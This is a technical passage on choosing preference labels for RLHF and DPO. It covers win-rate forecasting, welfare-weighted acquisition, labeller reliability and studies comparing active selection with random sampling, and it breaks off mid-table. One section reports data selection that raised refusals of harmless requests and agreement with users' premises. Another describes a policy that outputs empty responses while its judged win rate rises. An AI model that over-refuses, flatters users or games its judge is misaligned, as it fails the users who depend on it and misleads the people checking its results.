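The curve that Asghari and colleagues used for their projection is more useful over short distances. Suppose a pilot gives a win rate of 0.60 against the starting policy after 2,000 labels and 0.68 after 8,000. Rearranging the formula gives

(n/a)^(−b) = 2 × (1 − w)

The right-hand side is 0.80 at 2,000 labels and 0.64 at 8,000, so four times as many labels multiply it by 0.8. This gives b = log(1/0.8) / log 4 = 0.161. The value at 2,000 labels is also 0.8, so 2,000 is four times a, and a is 500.

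Each further fourfold increase multiplies the right-hand side by 0.8 again. At 32,000 labels it is 0.512, and the forecast win rate is 1 − 0.256 = 0.744. With human labels at $1.30 each, the costs are:

| Labels | Win rate | Cost of the step | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 8,000 | 0.60 to 0.68 | $7,800 | $975 |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | 0.68 to 0.744 | $31,200 | $4,875 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 0.744 to 0.795 | $124,800 | $24,375 |

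A project should stop when the next point costs more than it is worth. The slope of the curve gives this cost directly:

cost of the next point = price per label × n / (100 × b × (1 − w))

At 8,000 labels, one more point of win rate costs about $2,000. If a point is worth $5,000 to the project, labelling should stop at about 17,500 labels, with a forecast win rate of 0.718. Continuing to 32,000 would cost less than $5,000 per point on average over the whole step, but the last points would cost about $10,000 each. The price per point should also include the computing and staff time for each round.

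### How far to trust the forecast

A curve with two unknowns always fits two measurements exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true win rates in the example were 0.615 and 0.665, the gain from the last 24,000 labels would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The project can get more measurements without more labels by training extra policies on the first 1,000 and 4,000 labels it collected, and by repeating each run with different random seeds. It should keep the labels in their original order, because later responses came from policies trained on earlier labels. The judge, the test prompts and the opposing model must stay the same throughout. The curve cannot describe a policy that gets worse before it gets better, as Qwen's summaries did in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues.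 If a pilot shows such a dip, it needs to continue until the win rate is clearly rising.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies based on the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model on more than 200,000 prompts, using fixed reward models. The reward increased throughout training, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely changed. A forecast based on the reward would have overestimated later gains on these tests, so a project should fit its curve to win rates from an independent judge.

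The additional prompts came without new labels for the reward model, so the plateau does not mean that labels had stopped being useful. In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues increased the reward model's training data from an eighth of a set of 11,000 mathematics questions to the full set, and its ability to pick the best of several answers improved almost linearly. When a policy stops improving, a team should therefore check whether new labels would improve the reward model before it stops buying them.

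More data can make results worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, possibly because good prompts were scarce. A pilot that uses the best prompts first will make forecasts too optimistic, because the remaining prompts are worse.

Buying labels in stages limits the loss from a bad forecast. In the example, the curve predicts a win rate of 0.714 at 16,000 labels. The team can spend $10,400 to reach that number of labels, measure the actual win rate and refit the curve before committing the remaining $20,800.

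## Whose preferences the budget records

A win rate is an average, so it can rise while the policy gets worse for some of the people who use it. Most acquisition scores carry the same risk because they rank pairs by how much the model would learn from a label, regardless of whose preference it records.

### Two groups and one budget

Suppose a project serves two groups of users, A and B, who often want different answers. It has ten comparisons from each group and has the budget for human labels on two of the 20. An AI model labels the rest by predicting how likely the group is to prefer each response. The error of a prediction is its Brier loss, the square of the probability it gives to the wrong response. A human label counts as having no error.

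The AI model predicts eight of group A's ten comparisons perfectly, but on the other two it gives the wrong response a probability of 89%, an error of about 0.8 each time. On all ten of group B's comparisons, it gives the wrong response a probability of 63%, an error of about 0.4 each time. If a group's utility is 1 minus its average error, A starts at 0.84 and B at 0.60.

A label on one of A's two bad comparisons removes twice as much error as any label for B. A team that wants the largest average improvement will therefore use both labels on A, the group that was already better served. A's utility rises to 1.00 and B's stays at 0.60.

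### Average benefit, the worst-off or a priority group

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make this choice explicit. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), chooses the labels that maximise

welfare = the sum over all people of w × (U + ε)^ρ / ρ

where U is a person's utility, as defined above, and w is that person's weight. Members of a chosen target group get γ times the weight of everyone else. The parameter ρ controls how much the method favours people with low utility. At ρ = 1, an improvement counts the same whoever receives it, and at lower values it counts for more when the person is badly served. (At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power.) The constant ε was 0.5 in the main experiments, and larger values weaken the priority for the worst-off.

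Applied to the two groups, the formula gives these results:

| Aim | Labels for A and B | Utility of A | Utility of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit (γ = 1, ρ = 1) | 2 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Help the worst-off (γ = 1, ρ = −5) | 0 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Also give A priority (γ = 2, ρ = −5) | 1 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the first label goes to A because of its extra weight. That label raises A's utility, which makes another label for A less valuable, so the second goes to B.

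The best row depends on the project's obligations to its users. Aiming for average benefit gives the most benefit per label, but favours people whose errors take the fewest labels to fix. Helping the worst-off users lowers average utility by four points here. A priority group makes sense for a product with a particular purpose, such as Ding and colleagues' example of a tutoring assistant that gives more weight to users who want guiding questions than to those who want brief answers. But such a group may already be well served, and its extra labels leave fewer for everyone else.

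A project can also set a minimum utility for each group. Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget is large enough to meet every minimum, some set of weights meets them all at ρ = 1. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists further targets, including compromises in which no group can gain without another losing, and treats the choice between them as an open question.

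### How WAPA chooses labels

The true errors are unknown until someone buys the labels, so WAPA estimates them by having several other language models predict the same preferences. If p is the probability the original model gives to a response and m is the average from these reference models, the estimated error is

s = (p − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term is large when the reference models' predictions differ from the original model's, and the second is large when the reference models' predictions are uncertain. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the estimated error is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65.

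WAPA then works as follows:

1. Calculate how much each possible label would raise estimated welfare.
2. Choose the label with the largest gain.
3. Update the estimated utility of the person it belongs to.
4. Repeat until the budget is gone, then buy all the chosen labels.

Taking the largest remaining gain each time always produces the largest total here, because a label for one person does not change anyone else's utility and each further label for the same person adds no more than the one before. In other problems, a greedy rule like this can often miss the best combination.

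The proof covers only the estimated welfare. If the reference models share the original model's mistake, the estimated error is small and the comparison is probably never shown to a person. Shared mistakes seem most likely for people whose preferences are rare in the models' training data, and these are often the people that prioritizing the worst-off should help.

### What labels on 20% of the comparisons achieved

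Ding and colleagues ran their main experiment on Roleplay, a dataset in which a language model, rather than people, decided which response each invented persona would prefer. They trained policies on four regional collections, each with 67 to 77 personas and 41,000 to 47,000 comparisons. Each selection method chose 20% of the comparisons, and for those the dataset's existing labels stood in for human answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model labelled the rest and was then trained on the combined data with DPO.

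The main setting gave double weight to a random tenth of the personas (γ = 2) and strongly favoured badly served personas (ρ = −5). A policy trained only on AI labels had lower average utility than one trained only on true labels, and the table shows how much of that gap each method closed. Utility measures how well the policy predicts preferences on new comparisons. The ranges cover all four collections, with both familiar and new personas.

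| Selection method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 36% to 43% |
| Entropy | 40% to 49% |
| BAL-PM | 50% to 59% |
| WAPA | 75% to 86% |

Selecting comparisons by entropy, the uncertainty of the predicted label, did little better than random sampling, even though it used the same priorities as WAPA. It favours comparisons on which the original model is unsure, so it misses confident mistakes like the two in group A.

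The whole gap was only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and WAPA beat random sampling by 0.5 to 0.8 points. For the tenth of personas with the lowest utility, the advantage was 1.0 to 1.6 points. WAPA also had information that random sampling and entropy lacked, because it used three much larger language models as references. Their predictions for Roleplay took about 510 million tokens, which the label budget does not count. A project that already has such predictions should also try using them directly as AI labels.

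The choice of priorities changed the training data much more than the trained policy. Compared with equal weights, the main setting raised the target group's utility in the data by 3.7 to 4.1 points. With ρ = 1, doubling the group's weight raised it by 9 to 10 points and directed over a third of the budget to a tenth of the personas. But when Ding and colleagues trained policies with four settings on two of the collections, no measure of utility for familiar personas varied by more than 0.13 points. In the African collection, the target group scored 84.00 with equal weights and 83.98 in the main setting. The difference may have disappeared because one policy learns from everybody's labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence for buying labels where the AI model is likely to be wrong, but weak evidence that weights can protect a particular group.

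Thirteen people also ranked responses to 96 selected prompts by how well they suited the persona. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random sampling, 2.65 for entropy and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. These policies came from the equal-weight setting, and the raters judged on behalf of invented people.

Real people's preferences appear only in a test on OpinionQA, which contains survey answers from 3,130 people in four US regions. With equal weights, the average utility of the data was 58% to 60% with WAPA and 54% to 55% with random sampling. Entropy did slightly worse than random sampling in three of the four regions. Ding and colleagues did not train policies on this data.

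### When an expert's label is worth its price

A project can choose which person labels each comparison, as well as whether a person or an AI model does. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives every labeller a reliability, β, for each topic. The Bradley-Terry formula uses β times the reward gap, so a labeller with β = 0 picks at random and one with a high β nearly always picks the better response. A label's Fisher information becomes β² × p(1 − p) × d dᵀ, where p now depends on the labeller. The method uses D-optimal design to pick the best combination of pair and labeller.

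The last two columns compare an expert with β = 3 to an ordinary labeller with β = 1. They show how many of the ordinary labeller's labels one expert label is worth, first for estimating the reward model's weights and then as a guide to which response is better, using the factor (2p − 1)² from earlier.

| Reward gap | Ordinary labeller is right | Expert is right | Expert's worth for the weights | Expert's worth for the order |
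|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 1.7 |

An expert who charges four times as much is worth hiring only for the closest of these pairs. If each pair also costs money to prepare, the expert becomes better value, because expert labeling requires fewer pairs.

The value of 0.2 illustrates a theorem in the paper, that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative. An expert who always prefers the better response reveals which response is better but not by how much. A labeller who is wrong 12% of the time also reveals the size of the gap, through the frequency of the mistakes. The paper concludes that people from other fields can usefully judge legal answers alongside lawyers, but the benefit in the theorem comes only from predictable errors, not from a different point of view.

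To test the method, the researchers built 42,306 comparisons from the human ratings in PRISM and divided the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated each group's reliability from existing preference data, which did not count toward the budget of 5,000 labels. The resulting reward models picked one of two to four responses to each question. With batches of 50, the picked responses had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100 when the method chose both pairs and labellers, compared with 68.7 when both were random. Using the method to choose only the labellers gave 69.3, while using it to choose only the pairs gave 68.4, slightly worse than random. With batches of 100, the full method beat random selection by only half a point.

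This method counts labels without considering their price. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) include a fee for each labeller, and their algorithm decides at every step whether a question is worth asking and whom to ask. They tested it on small simulated problems, not language models. In one, the labellers were COVID-19 tests in a vaccine trial, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. The algorithm found the best vaccine while running few expensive tests.

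They also show how to estimate labellers' relative reliability by giving them the same comparison or, in practice, a set of similarly difficult comparisons with known answers. If one labeller is right 73% of the time and another 95%, their log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second has about three times the reliability.

However, both methods assume that all labellers have the same preferences, so on questions of taste they can misclassify people with unusual preferences as unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates may correlate with education or cultural background, and that an algorithm could then select people from some groups too rarely. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly questions are distributed among labellers. A project can also select labellers by expertise only for questions with checkable answers.

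### Strong and weak preferences

Ordinary preference labels do not record how strongly people feel, so training on them may not maximise average benefit, even when that is a project's only goal. Suppose 60% of users favour response A with a reward gap of 2, and 40% favour B with a gap of 4. B is better by 0.4 points on average, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A wins 54% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled labels therefore scores A higher, and labelling more pairs from the same population does not fix this.

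*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The paper proves that, under this model, choices and times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person labels only one pair. Its estimates beat those from choices alone on synthetic data and on a dataset of people choosing between sooner and later rewards.

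Nobody in these tests compared responses from a language model. When texts are long, annotators spend much of their time reading, so a slow choice may reflect the length of the responses more than a weak preference. Still, recording the times takes almost no extra effort, and researchers cannot recover them later.

### How selection changes a policy's behaviour

Selection can also change how a policy treats all its users. Zeng, Yang and Yang studied this in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026), using supervised fine-tuning data rather than preference labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the examples each selection rule chose, which made up 10% of the tokens in a pool of about 300,000 examples. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

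| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average length in tokens | Undue agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Highest quality score | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Quality with constraints | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

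Choosing examples by quality score gave the best task score, but the model also refused 50% more harmless requests than after random selection. Much of this comes from the selected examples, among which long answers were 1.68 times as common as in the pool, refusals 1.47 times, and answers that agreed with the user's premise 1.22 times. Choosing the examples the model predicted worst gave a similar task score but made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

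The constrained rule in the last row subtracts a penalty from the total quality score. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the selected examples and the whole pool in features such as length, refusals and agreement with the user. It removed most of the side effects but lowered the task score by 0.2 points. Balancing topics alone left most of the extra length. The constraint also uses the pool's mix as its target, although a model trained on a random sample of the pool still refused nearly one in ten harmless requests.

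Pairs selected for preference labelling may show a larger length gap between winning and losing responses than the pool does, or refusals may win more often. A project can check for both by also labelling a small random batch from the pool and comparing the two.

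## What experiments found when selection was compared with random sampling

Active selection has had a mixed record against random sampling since 2017, when researchers tested it on simulated robots and video games.

### Robots, games and early reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari game players. Three reward models, each trained on a different sample of the labels, predicted which clip the labeller would prefer in about ten times as many pairs as the labeller would see. The labeller then received the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

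The team tested this rule by replacing it with random choice, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program that knew the true score gave the labels. Selection made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) later summarised the result as a gain in about three quarters of the tasks.

Results were also mixed in other work on simulated control. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement led to a higher score than random sampling on a simulated running robot (113.7 against 96.1), but a lower one on a traffic-merging task (89.0 against 110.1). The dissertation *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* investigated the mixed results of Christiano and colleagues and found that the benefit of selection depends strongly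 on the environment and the task. In *LEMUR* (2026), selecting the most uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, but how much behaviour each comparison covered mattered more.

Gleave and Irving tested selection on language models with human labels, using the Reddit comparisons that Melo and colleagues later used for BAL-PM. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the highest acquisition score, until they had 4,096. One scoring rule favoured pairs whose winner was hardest to predict, and another favoured pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. The third, Thompson sampling, selected the item that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble scored highest. Over five runs each, none of the three rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random sampling.

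To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model trained on all the human labels. This gave them the exact probability of every label, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. Disagreement and error were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42. Even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

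Selection also had little room to improve on random sampling. Even a reward model of the same size trained on every available comparison agreed with the labellers on only 62% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou and Biyik also tested labels from crowdworkers in simulated control tasks. With these labels, none of the methods they compared did better with active selection than with random sampling. However, none learned to predict the labels well, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference.

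### The case for selecting confident rankings

Muldrew and colleagues reported the best-known gain for DPO. Their full method filters posts by entropy, then labels the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. A simpler version skips the entropy filter. In each round of the full method on Reddit summaries, the policy writes eight summaries of each of 8,192 random posts, and only the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy go on to the reward-gap ranking. A round therefore takes about 70,000 generated summaries to find 128 pairs. After each round, training restarts from the original model with all the labels so far.

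The team tested both versions on two tasks. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the trained policies on 1,024 test prompts, comparing their film reviews with the untrained model's and their summaries with ones written by people. The table gives average win rates over nine random seeds.

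| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gaps | Entropy, then largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

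The reported gain of 1 to 6 percentage points is for the simpler version. With selection, 256 Reddit pairs did as well as 512 random ones, and 512 film reviews did nearly as well as 768 random ones. These reductions in labels are approximate because most of the win rates have standard errors of around one point.

No rule stood out after the first 128 labels, since all the gaps are zero before training.

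Many of the selected pairs were ones that the policy had ranked confidently and GPT-4 ranked the other way, which supports the reasoning behind the rule. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice about 50 pairs. Human labels are noisier, so more of the disagreements between the policy and the labeller would be labelling mistakes, and the rule could favour those pairs.

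### The main counter-test

Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of prompt: ones that test harmlessness, ones that test helpfulness, and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The labellers were three reward models (a weak one based on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, and Beaver-7B, which specialises in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. They gave selection and random sampling the same label budget and ran each combination with three seeds.

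The team measured each policy's win rate against its own starting point and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The second measure shows whether the policy kept its general abilities.

Random sampling had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, prompts and labeller. It won all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model gave the labels, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows some of the largest differences in both directions and the result for the strongest labeller.

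| Prompts and policy | Labeller | Win rate, random | Win rate, selection | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
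| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

In the first row, random sampling produced a modest improvement. The policy trained with selection did slightly worse than the policy it started from, with a win rate of 49.0%.

The large drops in accuracy come from runs in which the policy stopped giving usable answers. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver labeller, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. A win rate from the labeller that trained the policy can therefore be high even when the policy has failed completely.

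Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. The clearest case is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With the Beaver labeller, it lost an average of 9.55 points under random sampling, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Those figures are consistent with two unharmed runs and one that lost about 28 points. No run collapsed like this under selection with either Beaver or DeBERTa.

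On UltraFeedback, however, a policy trained with selection also collapsed. For Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa labeller, the figures are consistent with one of the three runs losing about 31 points of accuracy and being beaten in almost every comparison. The other two runs would then have had win rates of about 64%, well below random sampling's 80.7%. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random sampling and in three under selection. If each of these falls reflects one bad run out of three, the difference is too small to show that selection protects a policy from collapse.

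The experiment tests only one selection rule, which is not the simpler one that Muldrew and colleagues recommend. None of the labels came from people, and no policy had more than 7 billion parameters. The paper is inconsistent about whether the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

Oh and colleagues also object that selection is slow, because a round of labelling and training took 181 seconds with it and 9 seconds without. This objection is strong when a cheap model provides the labels, but much weaker when people provide them at $1.30 each, since the extra 172 seconds per round would cost about 48 cents even if the processor cost $10 an hour.

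### One rule in two opposite directions

Several papers use Muldrew and colleagues' "preference certainty" rule as a baseline, but they don't all define it the same way. Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest gaps, and so do Oh and colleagues. The CoAct paper, by Xu and colleagues, describes Muldrew and colleagues' rule as labeling the pairs with the smallest gaps. A result for "preference certainty" in one paper may therefore not apply to the rule of that name in another.

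The reversed rule did fairly well on CoAct's mathematics and physics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy solved after four rounds of labels from GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers.

| Policy and problems | Before training | Random | Smallest gaps | Entropy, then smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
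| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

The combined rule beat random sampling in five of the six rows. Choosing pairs with small gaps may work here because two answers that the policy scores almost equally can still be one right and one wrong. A labeller with the answer key will label such a pair correctly, which avoids the labelling errors that near-ties usually cause.

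The first round shows roughly how much these scores vary by chance. By the paper's formula, all gaps were zero then, so the smallest-gap rule's selections were arbitrary. It still scored 3.6 points above random sampling on physics with Qwen3-4B and 1.8 points above on school mathematics with each model. Most of the differences after four rounds in the two mathematics tasks are no larger than these first-round differences.

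### The main comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons between selection and random sampling, including several from earlier sections.

| Study | What the rule selected | Labeller | Outcome measured | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips on which reward models disagreed | Program with the true score | Score in robot tasks and games | Better in about three quarters of tasks |
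| Gleave and Irving | Uncertain comparisons, by three rules | People | Reward model accuracy | No significant difference |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Pairs with the largest implicit gaps | GPT-4 | Policy win rate | 1 to 6 points higher |
| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then largest gaps | Reward models and GPT-5 | Policy win rate and benchmarks | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons |
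| Xu and colleagues (CoAct) | High-entropy prompts, then smallest gaps | GPT-5 with the answers | Problems solved by the policy | Higher in 5 of 6 comparisons |
| Melo and colleagues (BAL-PM) | Uncertain pairs on varied prompts | People | Prediction of preferences | About 33% fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs whose winner was still in doubt | People | Reward model accuracy | Higher |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two responses that might be the best | Reward model | Best of 100 responses | About 90% fewer labels |
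| Lin and colleagues (ActiveDPO) | Pairs with unfamiliar gradients | Reward model | Reward of the policy's responses | Generally higher |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a wide predicted gap | Language model | Policy benchmarks | More than twice the gain under DPO |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs with the most uncertain winner | Reward model | Policy win rate | Higher |
| Ye and Benton | Responses for an expert to critique | Language model | Grader's match with the expert | No clear difference |

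### Why the results disagree

Oh and colleagues suspect that responses freshly written by the policy are already varied and relevant, so a random draw from them is hard to improve on. The pool does matter. On the Reddit data, which contains many repeated posts, Gleave and Irving found that selecting by uncertainty alone did not beat random sampling, and neither did Melo and colleagues' method without its diversity term. In ActiveUltraFeedback, choosing pairs with a wide quality gap helped much less when the pool held only responses from strong models. But Muldrew and colleagues also selected from fresh responses by a single policy, and their rule beat random sampling.

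Another proposed explanation is that modern models start out so capable that any reasonable set of labels will do. In the CoAct experiments, the choice of selection rule hardly mattered for Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, where the model already solved 88% of problems. On physics, where it solved only 36%, the combined rule gained twice as much as random sampling, although that test was small. The benefit of selection therefore seems to depend more on the room for improvement on the task than on the strength of the model.

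A strong starting model also cannot explain why selection lost to random sampling. If all labels were equally useful, the two would tie, but random sampling won every comparison with a GPT-5 labeller. The largest-gap rule may simply become less useful as training goes on. With an implicit gap of 3, DPO gives a label a weight of 0.95 if it contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if it confirms it. The average weight depends on how often the policy is right:

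| Confident rankings that are right | Average weight of a label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.09 |

A near-tie always has a weight of about 0.5, so selecting large gaps makes sense only while the policy is often confidently wrong, which is most likely early in training. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues' training settings imply about 10,000 per run. The lead on film reviews had shrunk from six points at 256 labels to two at 768. But on Reddit it was still growing at 512, so budget size is a plausible but not an established explanation.

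Studies also differ in what they measure, and Melikidze and colleagues point out that most evaluate only the reward model or only the policy. In their own experiment, infomax produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did but a worse policy. The two studies in the table that found an advantage with human labels, by Melo and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun, measured only how well a model predicted preferences. None of the listed studies shows that selecting human labels leads to a better fine-tuned language model. Differences in measurement do not fully explain the conflicting results, because Gleave and Irving also measured prediction and found no advantage.

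Some random baselines were weaker than others, which exaggerates the gain from selection. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against random pairs from the starting policy, and the random baseline in the BAL-PM experiment often repeated posts. A weak baseline cannot explain the gain that Muldrew and colleagues found, because their two arms differed only in which pairs were labelled.

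A selection method can cover fewer pairs than random sampling with the same number of labels, which can make the comparison unfair. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which labellers judge pairs on several objectives, and each judgement on one objective counts as one label. Random sampling allocates each label separately, while ActiveDPO and APO have each selected pair judged on all the objectives. With three objectives and 300 labels, random sampling could cover up to 300 different pairs and ActiveDPO only 100. If random sampling did better, it might be because it covered more pairs rather than because ActiveDPO chose badly.

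## Testing a selection method on your own budget

The published comparisons disagree too much for a project to know in advance whether selection will help it. Running the comparison on its own prompts takes seven steps:

1. Fix the prompt pool, the way of writing candidate responses, and the training recipe.
2. Remove duplicate prompts and set a quota of labels for each topic.
3. Give selection and random sampling the same number of labels, from the same candidates.
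4. Repeat both arms with several random seeds.
5. Compare the trained policies using a judge that did not supply the labels.
6. Have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
7. Test both policies' general abilities on standard benchmarks.

### Making the comparison fair

The random arm should be as strong as the project can make it without much extra work, because almost any rule can beat a weak one. To remove duplicates from their training data, Banerjee and colleagues kept one pair per Reddit post in the human summary data and discarded synthetic conversations containing a five-word phrase that appeared in more than 5% of them. After this cleaning, random sampling and the selection rule fill the same quota for each topic. If the rule can choose from 16 responses to a prompt, the random arm should draw its pair from the same 16.

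Selection rules also have more settings to adjust than random sampling, which gives them extra chances to do well. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the reward model behind each of their active rules, while random sampling had nothing equivalent to tune. Their best rules beat random sampling by so much that tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, but tuning could explain a gain of a few points. A project can avoid this problem by using simulated labels to choose all settings before the comparison starts.

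Testing many rules creates a similar problem. If five useless rules each have a 5% chance of appearing to beat random sampling, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will appear to is about 23%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

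It also helps to run random sampling twice and compare the two runs as if one were the selection arm. Any difference must come from noise or a fault in the evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs a similar null test on two samples from the same model. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

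### Choosing the judge

A judge model tends to favour policies trained on data it produced. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each produce training data for a copy of the same small model, then judge the two resulting policies. They compared the win rate each judge gave the policy trained on its own data with the average of the win rates both judges gave that policy. The judge's own figure was higher by an average of 23.6% when the judges had written the responses for supervised fine-tuning, and by 5.2% when they had only given preference labels for DPO.

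Switching to another model from the same company reduced the bias but did not always remove it. In the supervised experiment, the bias was 8.9% with closely related judges and 2.8% with older ones. It also varied between model families, and the same test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found almost no bias.

A project that buys human labels avoids this problem unless it uses a reward model to select pairs. In that case, the selected pairs depend partly on that model's scores, so neither that model nor a closely related one should be used to evaluate the result.

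People should check more than a handful of the judge's verdicts. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 6 percentage points with 50 comparisons and 2.5 with 300.

### How many test prompts a verdict needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where n is the number of test prompts, δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two policies' results on one prompt. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a true difference of δ four times in five.

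Near a win rate of 50%, each policy's result has a variance of 0.25. If the policies respond to different prompts, the variances add up to 0.5, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 9,800 prompts per arm.

Giving both policies the same prompts removes some of this noise, because a prompt with a weak opposing response is easier for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to the variance of one model's result. That halves the number of prompts needed to about 4,900, with both policies responding to each one.

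With V at 0.25, the policies get different verdicts on about 1,225 of the 4,900 prompts. If selection has a 2-point advantage, it wins about 662 of these and random sampling wins 563. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the prompts where the verdicts differ.

Much of the remaining noise comes from random variation among a policy's responses to the same prompt, so averaging over several responses per prompt also helps. The last row of the table assumes that this variation accounts for two thirds of V.

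| Test design | Prompts to detect 2 points | Difference detectable with 2,048 prompts |
|---|---|---|
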